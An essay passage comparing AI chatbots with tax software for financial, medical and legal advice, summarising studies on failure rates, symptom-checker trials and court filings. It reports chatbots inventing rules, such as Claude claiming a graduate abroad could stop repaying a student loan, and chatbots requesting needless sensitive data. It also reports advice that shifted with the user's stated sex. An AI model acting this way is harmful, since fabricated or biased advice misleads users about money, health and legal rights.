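A language model can invent a different wrong rule for each customer, while a calculation engine applies the same rules to everyone, even if one is wrong. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) measured how often 18 models gave wrong financial advice on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, debt and tax. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn asked each question five times, for more than 10,000 answers. Leaving out one retired model, 57 percent of the answers failed.

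That figure sounds worse than it is, because an answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, including 18.4 percent that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of failures, or about 3.5 percent of all answers. An accountant who forgot to mention one deadline would also fail this test, and Saturn's published results don't include a score for human advisers.

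An omission can still do harm. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes Saturn's finding that models recommended people in debt pay off the highest interest rate first. This minimizes interest, but someone who follows it while behind on rent could be evicted. If Nina asked what to do with her refund, a good adviser would first check whether she owed any rent. In another answer, Claude invented a rule that let a graduate moving abroad stop repaying a student loan.

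The models did badly even on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Only 54 percent of those answers passed. On the hardest questions, where several tax rules interacted, 12 percent passed. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, passed 61 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 wrote nearly faultless tax programs a month later, so newer models might well do better. Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, which gives it a reason to emphasize the failings of general chatbots.

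Price matters more for chatbots than it did for tax software. Two tax programs that apply the law correctly calculate the same tax from the same entries, whatever they cost. In Saturn's test, however, free models failed 63 percent of the time and paid ones 49 percent. People who can't afford an adviser have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they are also the most likely to use the weaker free models.

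Connecting a model to reliable documents helps but doesn't remove the problem. Legal research companies sell tools that look up real cases before writing an answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools inventing or misstating material at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Tax software applied clear rules correctly nearly every time, so judging language models by its record would overestimate how well they handle such rules. That gap should shrink wherever a model can hand the work to a program, as it can in tax, but it is less obvious what program would decide whether Nina should go to court.

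### An interview and an open conversation

Tax software asks the questions, while most chatbots wait for the user to explain the problem. Nina can mention the camp nights to a chatbot without being asked, but only if she suspects that they matter. A good question in tax software would have shown her that they do.

Long before language models, online symptom checkers worked much like the tax interview, asking people a series of questions and then listing possible illnesses. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2015 review of 23 symptom checkers found they put the correct diagnosis first in only 34 percent of evaluations. Tax software had an easier job, because even a checker that collects every symptom correctly may not have enough information to settle the diagnosis.

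Language models cover far more medicine, but they depend just as much on what people tell them. Breda and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which models that read written medical cases directly included the right condition among their first three suggestions 94.9 percent of the time. When members of the public relayed the cases in conversation, the figure was 34.5 percent. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to incomplete or garbled descriptions. People acting out a written case may also leave out things they would mention if they were in pain.

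Breda and colleagues therefore studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse, and two chose their own follow-up questions. Some participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's first five suggestions.

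The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each was more accurate individually. The two that used the doctors' questions were right 77.5 percent of the time and the two that chose their own 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Since only the instructions differed, asking questions must have caused the improvement. A company could presumably make the same change to a tax or legal chatbot at little cost.

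*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 assessments on Symptomate, a public website that offered a fixed questionnaire and a language-model chat side by side in 2025. Users chose between the two instead of being randomly assigned, so any difference in results could reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

The Fitbit trial has weaknesses too. Only 1,228 participants, about 9 percent, reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it or received a wrong one. The researchers work for Google, which makes the model. In the trial, the chatbot's suggestions were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

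Naming an illness is also different from advising someone what to do about it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test on invented cases in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. More caution would have fixed the first problem but made the second worse. Nina could get a correct list of possible causes for her son's pain and still make the wrong decision about going to the emergency room.

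### What people tell a financial or legal chatbot

People also leave out details when they ask a chatbot for financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34 percent mentioned a dollar amount. A chatbot will answer someone who says only that money is tight, whereas tax software can't calculate anything until the user has entered an amount.

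The researchers fed these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year from age 22 to 89, updating the figures people had given, such as age and income, as the simulated lives went on. The advice was mostly sensible. It would have led nearly everyone to hold more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and to invest in diversified funds, an improvement on what most respondents were actually doing. The model also filled some gaps by itself. Only 6 percent of respondents mentioned cash on hand, but 84 percent of the answers covered it, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

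Its advice was weaker where a person's circumstances mattered most. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. When the researchers replaced people's own words with a structured prompt listing their full financial situation, the advice on spending improved. But in the same prompt they also told the model to act as a trained adviser, so the extra facts may not explain all of the gain.

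People's prompts also affected how much risk the model recommended. It suggested that men put a larger share of their savings into stocks than women. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex, and found that about two-thirds of the gap came from what men and women had written. The rest came from the model giving different advice for the same prompt when the label changed. All of these results are simulated, and real people may ignore advice or follow only part of it.

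In law, Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to each review 10 chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. The attorneys' main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots gave muddled accounts of people's options, including steps that could alert officials trying to deport them. At other times, the chatbots asked for sensitive information they didn't need, even though a conversation with a chatbot lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer.

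Escher and colleagues used only four attorneys as judges, and lawyers compete with chatbots for this work. They also didn't have the attorneys judge conversations between clients and human advisers. That comparison matters because GAO's undercover visits showed that human preparers can hear the facts and still get the return wrong.

In all three fields, as in the tax interview, the person's account of the facts limits the advice. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where researchers assigned people at random, and weakest in law. But Saturn's results suggest that vague accounts are not the only problem, because most answers failed even though its testers wrote nothing as vague as "money is tight". Claude, for example, invented a rule about student loans, which better questions would not have prevented.

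### Updates that nobody outside the company tests

Tax software companies release a new version each year, and the IRS tests its calculations before the filing season. AI companies can replace their models at any time, and no agency runs a comparable test on their models' advice. Changes in company policy can alter that advice even when the law stays the same.

Escher and colleagues turned their 65 court cases into test conversations, each with a description of the client's problem and three requests that would call for a lawyer, such as drafting a document. They ran these through 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and collected 26,910 responses. By the courts' standards, 58.4 percent of the responses contained legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Ordinary users wouldn't see this same rate, because the requests were designed to draw out such advice and many of the models are old.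 The rate also doesn't measure whether the advice was bad.

Under Anthropic's 2023 written principles, Claude was to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares Claude to "a brilliant friend" with a professional's knowledge of law, medicine and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, released under the older approach, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, released under the newer one. For example, someone facing foreclosure could have received a referral to a lawyer one year and a draft court filing the next.

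Frequent updates can also remove mistakes within months, whereas the same kinds of mistakes on tax returns persisted for decades. The history of tax software may therefore lead us to underestimate how fast the tools improve. But a better model doesn't make people describe their finances more fully. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with a newer OpenAI model and with one from Google.

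The legal status of chatbots is no more settled than it was for software. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, was practicing law. Texas then changed its statute to exempt software that carries a disclaimer. The insurer Nippon Life is now suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised someone with a claim against Nippon Life and drafted dozens of court filings. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. Escher and colleagues report that few states have updated their rules for chatbots.

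### People who had no adviser to begin with

Tax software mostly replaced pencil and paper rather than preparers. Something similar may be happening in American federal courts, where people can file a case without a lawyer. Excluding prisoners, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Its figures for 89 court districts imply a share of about 17 percent in 2025. The increase was largest in the kinds of case that take the most drafting, the work a language model makes easiest.

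Between 2019 and 2025, self-represented cases rose by 62 percent, or roughly 16,000 a year, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3 percent, or roughly 6,000. Even if all of those 6,000 had switched to a chatbot, most of the new self-represented cases would have to come from elsewhere, probably from people who would not otherwise have sued.

That makes a lawyer the wrong comparison for many users. A person who would otherwise miss a court deadline may be better off with mediocre advice, while someone who would have called a legal aid office may be worse off. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft their court documents with AI get worse results. But people who turn to a chatbot may have weaker cases that lawyers had already declined, so this could be another selection effect.
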